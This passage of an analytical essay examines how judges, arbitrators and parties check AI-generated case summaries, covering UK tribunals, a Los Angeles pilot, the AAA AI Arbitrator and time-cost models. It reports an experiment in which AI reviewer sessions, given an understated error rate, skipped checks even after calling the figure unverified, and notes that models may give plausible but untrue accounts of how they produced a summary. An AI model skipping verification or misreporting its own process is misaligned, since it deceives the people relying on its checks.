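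Few of McNall's reasons for using AI apply here. An asylum appeal normally involves a hearing, and the outcome often depends on whether the judge believes the appellant, so small distortions can do a lot of damage. For example, an appellant might say in one statement that he left home "around the end of March" and in another that he left on 28 March. If the timeline turns the first into "31 March", he appears to have contradicted himself. Unless the judge checks the date against the statement and sees the word "around", she may put the contradiction to him at the hearing and treat a confused answer as a sign that he is lying.

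The timing of the check also matters, because judges rely on a bundle summary when they plan their questions for the hearing. An issue missing from Copilot's list may also be missing from the template, and the judge may never ask about it. She can still find the omission while writing the decision, which is due within two weeks of the hearing, but by then the hearing is over and the appellant has left. Proposed statutory time limits for appeals by people who receive accommodation support may add to the pressure. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Senior President of Tribunals' Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a pilot to help the chamber meet those limits.

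AI experts and barristers told Eastern Eye that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring for errors before the justice system deploys them widely. HM Courts and Tribunals Service replied that the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate, and that AI does not contribute to analysing or balancing evidence or arguments.

The first part of that reply does not really answer the concern. A judge who dictates a decision knows what she meant to say and can correct the transcript without much trouble. Head Topics' *UK Immigration Judges Embrace AI to Speed Up Rulings, Sparking Debate*, a rewritten version of the story and so a weaker source, says judges are responsible for reviewing these transcripts before release. None of this helps a judge check a summary of several hundred pages that other people wrote.

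The second part is more relevant, and the tribunal does tell its judges not to use AI for analysis. But listing the issues requires deciding what the parties disagree about. If an appellant's lawyer raises a weak argument in one paragraph of a long submission, the list will either include it or leave it out. A judge might consider that choice clerical, while a lawyer whose argument was left out would probably call it analysis.

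Judges may also ask AI to comment on how fully a draft decision deals with the evidence and submissions, and to identify omissions. This use is promising because a citation check misses omissions. How well it works depends on whether the software compares the decision with the evidence itself or with summaries of it, which Eastern Eye's wording leaves unclear. If Copilot omitted a passage from the bundle summary and the judge then compares her decision with that summary, the passage will be missing from both. A comparison with the full bundle could find it, although *TriBench-Ko* found that models often fail to detect omissions.

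The chamber's live transcription tool is a separate product. According to the Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, the pilot reduced note-taking, produced documents faster and gave judges more time to engage with the parties. The unit gives no figures for any of these and does not say how many errors judges found or how long they spent correcting them.

The government has expanded the tool anyway. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a progress report from autumn 2026, says that the chamber now uses it nationally under the name Judicial Transcribe. The report also says that the tool is speeding up the preparation of decisions, but the entry gives no measurement of this effect. It lists as still in progress the tool's record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's format for telling the public how such tools work.

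Replacing a judge's notes with transcription could make summaries harder to check in one respect, because her notes give her something independent to compare them with. If she stops taking notes, the summary and the transcript behind it both come from the same software, so a misheard word will appear in both. She can still listen to the recording where there is one, but she would first need a reason to doubt the word. Over 90 per cent of hearing rooms in the courts service's tribunal buildings now have recording equipment, according to the tribunals' annual report.

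The ministry has published larger numbers for a sister tool in the probation service. By June 2026 the tool had summarised over 800,000 meetings with offenders, "equivalent to around 133,000 hours", according to Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court*. That is about ten minutes a meeting. The report does not make clear whether these are hours of conversation or hours of work saved, or whether anyone subtracted the time probation officers spent correcting the summaries. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how much time a tribunal judge would save.

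Ministers' answers to Parliament do not show how judges have checked summaries. In October 2025 Sackman (2025), in *Courts*, said that the Judicial Office had bought 300 licences for a fuller version of Copilot for senior judges. In November Sackman (2025), in *Courts*, added that judges' use of Copilot had undergone a data protection impact assessment, which deals with personal data and would not normally test whether a summary omits evidence. In December a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of AI tools in the courts. Levitt (2025), in *Courts*, replied by pointing to the judiciary's guidance and the courts service's principles for responsible AI, and gave no findings on accuracy or time.

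In asylum appeals, a mistake may come from an earlier AI summary, because the Home Office also uses AI to summarise asylum cases before it decides them. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign group's investigation published in October 2026, found that the department's specialists had checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. The samples showed higher error rates than the pilot had. The figure does not include any checks by individual caseworkers. When the Home Office refuses a claim, its decision goes into the appeal bundle. If the decision repeats a mistake from an AI summary, Copilot can summarise the decision accurately and still pass the mistake on to the judge. To find it, she would have to check what the appellant originally said.

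### Draft rulings in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles County, about six civil judges are testing Learned Hand, a platform that summarises legal filings and drafts tentative rulings, which in California are provisional decisions that a judge may change after hearing argument. The pilot will run into early 2027 and cost just over $300,000, or about $50,000 a judge, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. The software can condense hundreds of pages of filings and imitate a judge's writing style from samples. The court requires the judges to review and edit any AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, but the article mentions no set method or minimum time for doing so.

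The company says that its Deep Verify feature checks every sentence of a draft against the sources it cites. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, says that judges can also look at those sources themselves. The automated check should save time on references that are wrong. It is less suited to motions for summary judgment, one of the main jobs for which judges will use Learned Hand in the pilot. In these motions, one side asks to win without a trial because there is no real dispute about the facts. A single sworn statement from the other side can be enough to defeat such a motion. If the draft leaves that statement out, every sentence in it could pass Deep Verify and the ruling could still be wrong.

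Some lawyers and judges are more worried about anchoring. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, said that a tentative position greatly influences a judge who has not yet reached her own, even when it comes from a law clerk. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, who did not want to be named, made a similar point about AI drafts. Both were talking about proposed rulings, and a neutral summary would presumably influence a judge less. A draft that contains both a summary and a result is a harder case, because the judge reads the evidence already knowing what it is supposed to prove.

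The court's spokesman also compared the tool with human staff, but drew the opposite conclusion. He said research attorneys and clerks have long summarised filings for judges without displacing the judge's independent role. The comparison is fair when it comes to influence, but there is an important difference in checking. A judge can ask a clerk which declarations she read and why she left one out, and the clerk can answer from memory. A language model asked the same questions will generate a plausible explanation, which may not describe how it produced the summary.

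Klapper says that court systems in ten states, including the Michigan Supreme Court, already use Learned Hand. Rodriguez mentions in a footnote that he has tested it but does not report how it performed. The Los Angeles report appeared a month after the pilot began and gives no results. The court will not have full results before 2027.

### Plans for the Crown Court

The AI assistants announced for the Crown Court in June 2026 are at an earlier stage. The Ministry of Justice says it will develop them with legal experts and AI companies to help with routine casework, including research and case analysis. It will try them first in "highly controlled environments" and consider a wider rollout only if they meet the standard judges and lawyers require. Those trials have not yet taken place, so there are no judges' checks to describe, and the thousands of hours ministers hope to save are still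 a forecast.

Case analysis is a broader task than McNall's summaries of five submissions, and the immigration tribunal tells its judges not to use AI for analysis. The ministry has not explained how it will divide the work between the assistant and the judge. The division matters in a criminal trial because a judge who receives an analysis of the prosecution evidence has to check the reasoning as well as the facts. For example, she might confirm that two phones were in the same street on the same evening and still need to decide whether that shows their owners met.

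Ian Jeffrey, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told Legal Futures that the pilot needs a thorough evaluation and the results should be public. A controlled trial could collect what is missing from the accounts so far. The ministry could record how long each judge spends comparing a summary with the papers, which documents she opens and what she corrects. It could also ask a second reader to read the full file afterwards and list anything material that the summary left out and the judge did not notice.

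## What can the parties check, and in what time?

In most disputes the parties and their lawyers already know the file, because they chose the exhibits and wrote the submissions. If they see an AI summary before the judge or arbitrator uses it, they can often spot a missing argument from memory, which a judge who is new to the papers cannot do. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private arbitrations in the United States, has a system called AI Arbitrator that summarises a case and drafts a decision for a human arbitrator. The parties can comment on the summaries first, according to the association's guide to the system, also titled *AI Arbitrator*.

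### Why parties make good checkers, and poor ones

A party has a strong reason to look for mistakes that hurt its case. In the warehouse example, Mr Doyle's lawyer would object to the invented crowbar and to the firm identification. She would also notice that the summary leaves out the witness's quarrel with her client, because she was planning to ask about it.

A party that sees a mistake in its own favour may leave it alone, so checking by the parties works well only if both sides take part. Even then, they may not point out a missing fact that suits neither of them. Suppose a builder and a property owner are arguing over an unpaid bill, and both ignored a safety inspector's warning. If the summary omits the warning, neither has much reason to mention it. That may not matter in a private dispute about money, but in a case about where a child should live, the judge may need to know things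 that both parents would prefer to leave out.

Parties also seem to value being asked for their comments. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) observes that they often feel a judge or arbitrator has not adequately understood their evidence or arguments. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that Bridget McCormack, the association's president, at first underestimated how much people like this part of the process. Feiner also describes a 2022 study of hypothetical cases, in which people preferred human judges but thought that speaking before an AI judge was fairer than having no chance to speak. The study measured how fair a procedure seems and did not test whether the parties' comments make a summary more accurate. A party can feel well heard even if the summary omits a point that she has forgotten herself.

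The parties bear the cost of checking summaries. A lawyer can quickly check a summary of a submission she wrote last week, but she will need longer to check one of the other side's exhibits. Her client will probably pay for the time, and in a small dispute may reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the money.

People without lawyers know what happened, often better than anyone, but they may not know which facts matter legally. If Mr Doyle were defending himself, he might be glad that the summary left out the quarrel over money, because the quarrel could suggest he had a motive for breaking in. He might not realise that it also gave the witness a motive for accusing him.

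### How the American Arbitration Association asks the parties

The system handles two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. It began with construction cases and now also covers commercial ones. Both sides must agree to use it. The steps below come from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, and the association's guide.

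1. The claimant files a claim and pays $2,500. The respondent has 10 business days to agree to the process and give a brief response.
2. The claimant submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the respondent does the same, and the claimant replies. Each has 10 business days. A respondent with a counterclaim gets another 10 to reply on that.
3. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law that each party submits. The parties confirm that these summaries are correct, or edit them.
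4. The AI writes summaries of the case as a whole, including the positions, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on them in what the rules call the Parties' Feedback stage.
5. The human arbitrator reads the summaries and comments, and reviews the list of key issues. The AI analyses each issue, the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis, and the AI drafts an award (the arbitrator's decision).
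6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs the award.

The parties have more control in step 3 than in step 4. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) says the AI generates editable descriptions of the exhibits and authorities, so the parties can correct mistakes in them themselves. If they find a mistake in the case summary, they can only tell the arbitrator. This is sensible because the case summary covers both sides, and neither should be able to rewrite it.

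The rules are less clear about how much of the case summary each side can comment on. They let the parties comment on summaries of "their claims, evidence, exhibits, and legal authority", which could mean each party's own material or everything both have filed. The association's guide refers to summaries of the case and the parties' positions, which suggests the wider reading. The parties would also catch more errors if they could comment on everything. An admission in the owner's emails may be the most useful fact the builder has, and only the builder has a reason to check that the summary includes it.

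The parties can correct the material that the AI reasons from, but not mistakes it makes afterwards, because they never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the case summary describes a notice of delay accurately but the draft award gives the wrong date for the notice, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the decision becomes final.

The American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, calls the parties the "first level of human oversight". The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting deficiencies. But according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions.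 Feiner writes that arbitrators in the AI process receive neatly packaged summaries, while in an ordinary case they might have to go through hundreds of pages. If arbitrators rely on the summaries, the parties may be the only people who compare them with the whole record.

### How long the parties have

The rules do not give the length of the feedback stage. The platform shows a due date on the feedback screen, so parties presumably learn the deadline there. Each side can request one extension of five business days per "submission period", but the rules elsewhere list the feedback stage separately from the submission stages. A party who wants longer to check a summary may therefore have no right to more time. The two sides can agree to pause the case for up to 30 calendar days, although an opponent who likes the summary has little reason to agree.

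The award is due no later than five business days after the feedback deadline, unless the American Arbitration Association extends the date in unusual and exceptional circumstances. The arbitrator may have only those five days to read the comments, settle the list of issues, review the AI's analysis and finish the award. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the five days could start as soon as the parties had finished giving feedback. The current rules count only from the deadline, so parties who comment early give the arbitrator more time to consider their comments.

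The association projects that a typical case will reach an award in 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). But if the respondent takes the full 10 business days to answer the claim, and the parties use all the time allowed for the two main submissions and the claimant's reply, eight weeks will pass before the feedback stage begins. So the association must be assuming that people file early or that the count starts later, and either way the projection leaves little time for a long check.

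The projection was also not based on any completed cases when Akin Gump reported it in February. *The AI Arbitrator* (Quinn Emanuel, 2026) notes that the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award by March 2026. The association's guide now cites "early results" for a time saving of 20 to 25 per cent, but the association gave the same figure in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed it to early testing. The association does not say whether the saving accounts for the hours that parties spend checking.

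### What happens if a party objects or says nothing

A party's comments go to the arbitrator with the summaries. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* explains that this is meant to give the arbitrator "a clearer record". The rules do not require the arbitrator to answer an objection, or the AI to rewrite the summary. But they let the association or the arbitrator decide what to do in situations the rules don't cover, so an arbitrator could presumably ask for a corrected summary and show it to both sides.

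A party may not find out whether the arbitrator accepted its correction until the award arrives, or even then, because the award needs only brief reasoning. After the award, the party has 10 business days to ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical or calculation errors, which do not include an exhibit missing from a summary. The feedback stage is therefore the parties' last chance to raise most mistakes about the evidence with the arbitrator.

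If a party doesn't respond, the case continues, because the date for the award depends on the feedback deadline, not on a reply. The rules do not say that silence counts as agreement, though some of the association's other descriptions come closer to treating it that way. For example, the launch announcement says that human arbitrators take over once the parties have validated the AI's understanding of their submissions, and it does not cover summaries that nobody answered.

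The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), an update from January, says that when a party misses deadlines or provides nothing, the platform organises the available information and flags the gaps for the arbitrator. It would help if this also applied to the parties' feedback on the summary, because an arbitrator who isn't told that no comments were received may assume that both parties approved it, and not know to check it more closely.

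A party may sometimes be silent because of a software fault. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 list four unfixed faults, two of which could hinder a party's check. In some cases the case summary does not appear after a party has submitted its documents, and in others the screen wrongly indicates that the claimant filed no position statement. The association asks users who encounter these faults to contact it so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has everything. It had just fixed another fault, in which the feedback screen and the case tracker showed different times for the deadline. The same release added more detailed descriptions to the AI's timelines, along with citations where applicable, which should make dates quicker to check.

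### Older procedures for checking a text

Courts asked people to check important texts long before AI. In the civil courts of England and Wales, Practice Direction 40E covers written judgments delivered some time after the hearing. The parties' lawyers normally receive a confidential draft by 4 pm on the second working day before the judge issues the judgment. If it is due on Thursday morning, they receive the draft by Tuesday afternoon and have one full working day to check it. They can point out typing errors and factual slips and ask the judge to deal with an issue she has overlooked, but they are not supposed to reargue the case.

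One day is very little time to check a draft judgment, but the English lawyers have worked on the case for months and the judge has finished her own work on the text. They see her reasons as well as her account of the evidence. In the American Arbitration Association's process, the parties check summaries before the human arbitrator has reviewed them, and never see the reasoning in draft. These parties are likely to find more mistakes, and so to need more time per page, than English lawyers checking a draft judgment.

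The parties have even less time to check a summing-up. If an English judge misstates the evidence to a jury, the advocates can tell her while the jurors are out, and she can correct the mistake before they begin to deliberate. No rule sets a number of hours for this. The advocates hear the summing-up once and compare it with their notes and memory, much as the judge in the eBriefReady account must do with her AI draft. Advocates also have tactical reasons to keep quiet. For example, a defence lawyer will not usually remind the judge of damaging evidence that she forgot.

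English judges already tend to discuss their legal directions with the advocates in advance. A judge who used AI to draft the factual part could share that too, perhaps the evening before. Both sides could check it against the papers for omissions, and the judge could still reject a change that merely helped one side.

American courts allow far more time for checking a deposition transcript. Under Rule 30(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the witness has 30 days to review the transcript after learning that it is available, and to list any changes "in form or substance", with reasons. The witness or a party must ask for this review before the deposition ends. Courts disagree about how much a witness can change the substance of an answer. If nobody asks for a review, or the witness makes no changes, the transcript stands as the court reporter took it.

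A witness can have 30 days to check a transcript of what she said. Checking a summary is much harder, because she or her lawyer must judge whether it includes enough of what she said, as well as whether the words are right. An accurate transcript is the best starting point for that check. An AI summary written before the 30 days are up may rely on answers that the witness later changes.

Under Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can use a summary, chart or calculation to prove what is in records too voluminous for the court to examine conveniently, but it must let the other parties examine or copy the originals or duplicates at a reasonable time and place. The rule sets no number of days, so in a dispute the judge decides what is reasonable. An amendment in December 2024 made clear that the court can admit the summary whether or not the underlying records are in evidence.

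Rule 1006 is a good model for AI summaries because it gives the opponent what she needs to find an omission. Links from each sentence to a cited page would not show her what the summary left out. The rule also leaves her free to object to the summary or criticise it at trial, and does not require her to certify that it is right.

### Summaries that the parties file themselves

When a party files its own AI summary, the opponent and the judge may end up checking it. The First-tier Tribunal encountered unchecked case summaries in *Elden v HMRC* (2026). *Hancox v Sutherland* (2026), in the Employment Appeal Tribunal, involved the related problem of leaving the checking to an opponent.

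The work is divided very unevenly between the parties. Suppose a party asks a chatbot for summaries of 20 cases and files them ten minutes later. If her opponent needs 15 minutes to find each judgment and read the relevant part, checking them all will take him five hours. He can't safely skip any, because the judge might believe the one he skipped. She could have done the same checking herself and cut the list to the four cases that mattered.

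The Upper Tribunal's statement of truth makes the party that cites a case responsible for checking it. Whoever signs the statement confirms that the authority exists, can be found and supports the proposition it is cited for. An invented case fails the first test, and a real case name with the wrong citation should fail the second. The third test is the most useful for checking summaries, because nobody can honestly confirm it from search results alone. Someone has to read the judgment, or at least the part that decides the point.

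But the statement does not fully deal with omissions. A judgment may support a proposition in one paragraph and limit it in the next, and a summary that quotes only the first paragraph could arguably pass all three tests. The statement also concerns legal authorities, so it would not cover a party's AI summary of witness evidence. To check such a summary, an opponent needs access to the source record and enough time to read it, as Rule 1006 provides.

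### Should silence count as agreement?

There is a good case for treating a party's silence as final agreement to the summary. If a party can ignore a summary and complain only after losing, it gets two chances at the same decision and its opponent pays for both. Arbitration is supposed to be quick and cheap, and people who use the association's system have agreed to its rules. A lawyer who had a clear summary of her own submission for ten days and overlooked a missing argument is in a weak position to blame the arbitrator. The rule would also encourage parties to take the check seriously.

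A party may stay silent for many reasons. She may have read the summary closely and found nothing wrong, but she may also have missed the notice, been unable to afford her lawyer's time, or waited for a summary that never appeared on the screen. Even if she read it, she may not have noticed that something was left out. She also has to respond before she knows how the arbitrator will use the summary, so a missing email may seem trivial even if the award later depends on whether the builder gave notice in time.

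It also matters what a party would be agreeing to by staying silent. She might fairly lose the right to delay the case, or to complain later about an obvious mistake in the summary of her own arguments. It would be much harder to justify treating her silence as proof that the summary is complete, or as an admission that the facts in it are true. For example, HMRC could have disputed every claim the taxpayers made while accepting that McNall's summaries of the tax submissions reported those claims accurately.

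The stronger objection to treating silence as agreement is that an arbitrator who takes silence as confirmation has less reason to open the exhibits. The parties, however, may have stayed silent because the association's promise of human review led them to expect that she would open them. The arbitrator and the parties would then each rely on a check that the other had not done. Silence should therefore let the case move on, but it should not reduce what the arbitrator has to read, and the file should show that nobody commented.

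A short time limit can still be fair. One working day may be enough for two lawyers to check a three-page summary of their own written arguments. It would not be enough for an asylum appellant without a lawyer to check a summary of several hundred pages in a language he reads poorly, and the judge could infer almost nothing about the summary's accuracy from his failure to reply.

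## When does checking cost more time than the summary saves?

An AI summary saves time only if prompting the tool, checking the result and dealing with its mistakes take less time than the work would have taken without it. Mistakes that nobody finds count too, because a judge who relies on one may later have to correct a decision or hold a new hearing. In words:

net saving = time without the tool − (prompting time + checking time + expected repair time + expected later cost of missed errors)

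"Expected" means the average over many summaries. If one summary in five contains a serious error that takes an hour to repair, the expected repair time is 12 minutes per summary, although most summaries need no repair.

As a formula, with H for the time without the tool, P for prompting time and V for checking time:

net saving = H − [P + V + q × s × R + q × (1 − s) × c]

Here q is the chance that the summary contains a serious error, s is the chance that the check finds it, R is the time needed to repair it, and c is the number of hours lost later if the checker misses it. A longer check raises s, but it also raises V, which uses up some of the time the tool saved.

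Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses nearly the same formula to argue against timing AI tools with a stopwatch. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst is faster by the stopwatch, but someone else will have to find the two wrong figures, and the calculation should include that person's time.

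### A 500-page transcript

Suppose a clerk needs a summary of a 500-page transcript. At 25 pages an hour, the common estimate that Judge Rodriguez quotes in *Judging AI*, writing it by hand would take 20 hours. The other figures are assumptions:

- Prompting takes half an hour.
- A full re-reading takes 10 hours, or an hour for every 50 pages.
- The summary contains 100 statements, each with a pinpoint citation. Looking one up takes 90 seconds, so a citation check takes 2.5 hours.
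- One summary in five contains a fabrication or distortion that matters, and one in five omits something material.
- The citation check finds 80 per cent of the fabrications and distortions but none of the omissions. The full re-reading finds 90 per cent of every kind of error.
- Repairing an error takes half an hour.

In 100 such summaries, the clerk would miss 40 errors with no check, 24 with a citation check and four with a full re-reading. The 24 include all 20 omissions, on the assumption that a citation check never reveals one. In practice, the clerk might notice an omission if the missing line is next to a cited one.

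The table shows the average number of hours saved per summary, depending on what a missed error costs later.

| Later cost of a missed error | No check | Citation check | Full re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 15.5 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| 30 hours | 7.5 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| 100 hours | −20.5 | −7.1 | 5.3 |

Not checking saves the most time if a missed error takes less than about 16 hours to deal with. The citation check is best between 16 and 38 hours, and the full re-reading is best above 38 hours. A mistake in a summary for a scheduling conference will rarely take 16 hours, because the lawyers in the room can correct it in minutes. A mistake in the findings of fact can lead to an appeal, and two legal teams and the appeal judges could easily spend more than 38 hours on that.

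At about 233 hours, even the full re-reading saves no time, because it still misses a few errors. The example makes the tool look slightly worse than it should, because it treats the human-written summary as perfect. People also make mistakes when they write summaries, so a fair comparison should count only the extra errors that the tool introduces.

The 20-hour estimate affects whether the tool is worth using, but not which check is best. If the clerk takes longer, as Rodriguez's staff did, every number in the table rises by the same amount. The assumptions about errors matter more. If only one summary in 20 had a material omission, the full re-reading would be the best choice only if a missed error added about 116 hours of work or more.

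A court will struggle to find reliable figures to use instead. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reviews the AI rules and guidance that apply in New York's courts. Williams, who works at one of the state's appellate courts, finds that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but don't provide the values of c and s, because they don't grade how serious the failures are or measure how likely a checker is to catch them.

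The checking times are also uncertain. If a transcript page has about 250 words and the clerk reads 250 words a minute, reading 500 pages takes eight hours and 20 minutes. That leaves only an hour and 40 minutes of the ten hours for comparing the transcript with the summary. The citation check could take much longer than 2.5 hours, since a statement may rest on several passages; one sentence in the account by Rodriguez's intern cites four. If each statement took more than six minutes to check, the clerk could re-read the whole transcript in less time.

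Williams argues that finding an omission requires redoing the work the tool was supposed to do. For a summary this is only partly true, because the checker has to repeat the reading but not the writing, so a full re-reading in the example takes 10 hours instead of 20. Even if the tool produced perfect summaries instantly, a clerk who re-read every transcript could finish the job at most twice as fast as by hand.

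Lijo finds a similar limit in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts needed 404 minutes to do a typical task themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If an expert reviews everything, AI can't make the work more than 3.7 times as fast, however quickly it drafts.

### How long to keep checking

Lijo also models how long a check should last. The model treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error that is there, after V minutes, is:

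s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/t)

Under an exponential model, a checker who takes five minutes on average to find an error has a 63 per cent chance of finding it within five minutes, 86 per cent within ten and 95 per cent within 15. Each extra minute adds less to that chance than the one before, so the checker should stop when another minute is expected to save less than a minute of later work.

If an error takes ten minutes to fix during the check but ten hours to deal with later, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. A checker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the tool makes errors in 10 per cent of them, but less than a minute if it makes errors in 1 per cent. In both cases, about 0.85 per cent of drafts will still contain an error after the check. The better tool saves time but doesn't make the final work more accurate, because the checker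 spends less time on each draft.

This model best fits checks of court summaries in which the checker is looking somewhere the error could be found. A clerk who spends five hours checking citations instead of two and a half may notice more distortions, but the extra time won't reveal what the summary left out.

Lijo tested parts of the model in an experiment with AI reviewers instead of human ones. Each reviewer was a separate session of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and checked a brief containing nine financial figures for three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. Reviewers could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. They caught 32 per cent of the planted errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three, and all of them with nine, which covered every line.

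The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. On those figures, a full check saved time overall if more than 4.5 per cent of the briefs were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, 96 per cent of them checked either everything or nothing. In another test, 30 per cent of the briefs were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewers that the rate was 3 per cent. Of 40 reviewers, 29 looked up nothing, and 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When reviewers knew the true rate, no finished brief contained a wrong figure. On the instructions' figures, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

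Warning reviewers to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference. Of the 40 reviewers who received the warning, 26 described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment shows how badly a check can go wrong when the checker misjudges the error rate, but it can't show how a judge would behave. It used a single model and short briefs, and none of the planted errors was an omission. Lijo works on an AI product and wrote the paper with substantial help from Claude.

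### Half an hour after a week-long trial

At 90 seconds a statement, the judge in the eBriefReady testimonial could look up 20 statements during her half-hour check of a summing-up. Re-reading the transcript of a week-long trial would take her 20 hours, assuming 1,000 pages and a pace of 50 pages an hour. So a half-hour check can work only if she relies on her memory and notes to spot what is wrong or missing.

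The hours the judge spent listening to the evidence don't count as checking time, because she would have been in court with or without the tool. The 20 hours of reading would count for a judge who took over the case from a colleague.

The result also depends on whose time the court counts. Suppose the tool saves the judge five and a half hours on each summing-up, but a missed error can lead to a new trial with 25 hours in court. If only the judge's time counts, the saving disappears when more than about one in five summings-up leads to a retrial. If the court also counts the time of two advocates, a clerk and 12 jurors, a retrial takes 400 person-hours, and one retrial for about every 70 summings-up is enough to cancel the saving. A court that records only judges' hours could therefore report a saving while the justice system loses time. Hours are also a poor measure of the harm if an error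 leads to a wrongful conviction.

### What a sample can show

A court might hope to check less by first showing that its tool is rarely wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below q, the court needs to check about 3/q randomly chosen items and find no errors. For a rate below 2 per cent, that means about 150 items.

The rule follows from the chance of getting a clean sample by luck. If 2 per cent of items are wrong, a randomly chosen item has a 0.98 chance of being right, and the chance that 149 in a row are right is 0.98 to the power of 149, or just under 5 per cent. So 150 clean results would be surprising if the true error rate were 2 per cent or more. If the court finds one error among the 150, it can claim only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent.

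The court also has to decide whether each item it checks is a single statement or a whole summary. Checking 150 cited statements at 90 seconds each takes less than four hours. But even if only 2 per cent of statements were wrong, a 100-statement summary would contain two errors on average. To cover omissions, the court has to check whole summaries, and at ten hours of re-reading each, 150 checks would take 1,500 hours, or about 40 working weeks.

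This kind of test took little effort in Lijo's experiment because a program could compare each figure with the published accounts. The AI that normally wrote the briefs made no mistakes in 140 of them, which is enough to put its error rate below about 2.1 per cent. Summaries of a witness's testimony would be harder to test because there is no equivalent list of everything material in it.

A good result also applies only to the kind of work the court tested. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool on short documents and then relies on it for a large set of long ones. The vendor may also change the model, sometimes without renaming it. Williams also says that statistical methods don't apply to AI-written documents, because each one is a particular piece of writing. That seems too strong, since a court can still measure how often a tool makes mistakes on similar files.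 But a judge can't use that error rate to determine whether a particular summary contains a mistake.

Suppose a court produces 5,000 summaries a year and establishes from a random sample of 150 that fewer than 2 per cent have a serious error. Nearly 100 could still be wrong. The accuracy of the others doesn't help a litigant whose summary is wrong, and there was only a 3 per cent chance that the sample would include it.

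Professional rules differ on whether good test results justify checking less. Williams reports that the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers verify less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on" a tool's results. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for judges has no such exception, so a judge in England and Wales has to read the documents however well the tool has performed.

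### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, doubts that AI saves lawyers much time. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), he argues that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, so the net value of AI is often negligible. In a passage quoted in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he defines net value as the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification, which includes checking for completeness as well as accuracy.

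Yuvaraj argues that checking is unavoidable because a language model reproduces patterns in its training data with no built-in connection to the facts, its users can't see how it reached a result, and lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) adds that mistakes have more serious consequences as people trust AI more. Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis and accepts that the technology can be useful in some contexts. He is mainly discussing lawyers' research, drafting and document review, not judges' summaries.

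Above the Law gives the example of a research task that would take ten hours by hand. AI does it quickly but produces 25 citations, which the lawyer could easily spend eight hours or more checking. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation. If each took ten minutes, checking would take just over four hours and the tool would still save more than half the time. The example is a guess, so it doesn't show how large the saving usually is.

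Yuvaraj's argument is strongest where the duty to check stays the same however good the tool is. In Lijo's model, people check less as the tool improves, but a better tool doesn't shorten the reading for a judge who must always read the underlying documents. A summary can still save time in such cases. In the transcript example, a full re-reading leaves a saving of more than nine hours, before accounting for missed errors, because writing takes up half the time of the manual job. The saving is much more likely to disappear with a 20-page application that the judge would have read without writing a summary.

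A practitioner's reply in Slaw, *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), points out that Yuvaraj offers no timing data. It also argues that lawyers already verify everything, including memos by junior colleagues, and that editing a draft is faster than writing one. If a judge would have checked a clerk's summary anyway, that checking time belongs in H, and only the extra time spent checking the AI's version counts against the tool. This is a good point, although a judge may need to check less when she knows the clerk's work. The article also has no timing data to support its claim about editing.

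A reader replied in the comments that invented cases create work that ordinary research doesn't, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case before concluding that it doesn't exist. The reader also thought that checking for what AI leaves out is as much of a burden as checking what it includes.

Some answers are much quicker to verify than to find, which is a better reply to Yuvaraj. If a judge asks the tool where a witness in the Texas trial said how long curbside voting can take, and it points to line 24 of page 707, she can confirm the answer in under a minute. Finding the line herself could mean searching more than 5,000 pages. The English guidance similarly says that AI may help judges find material they "would recognise as correct but have not got to hand".

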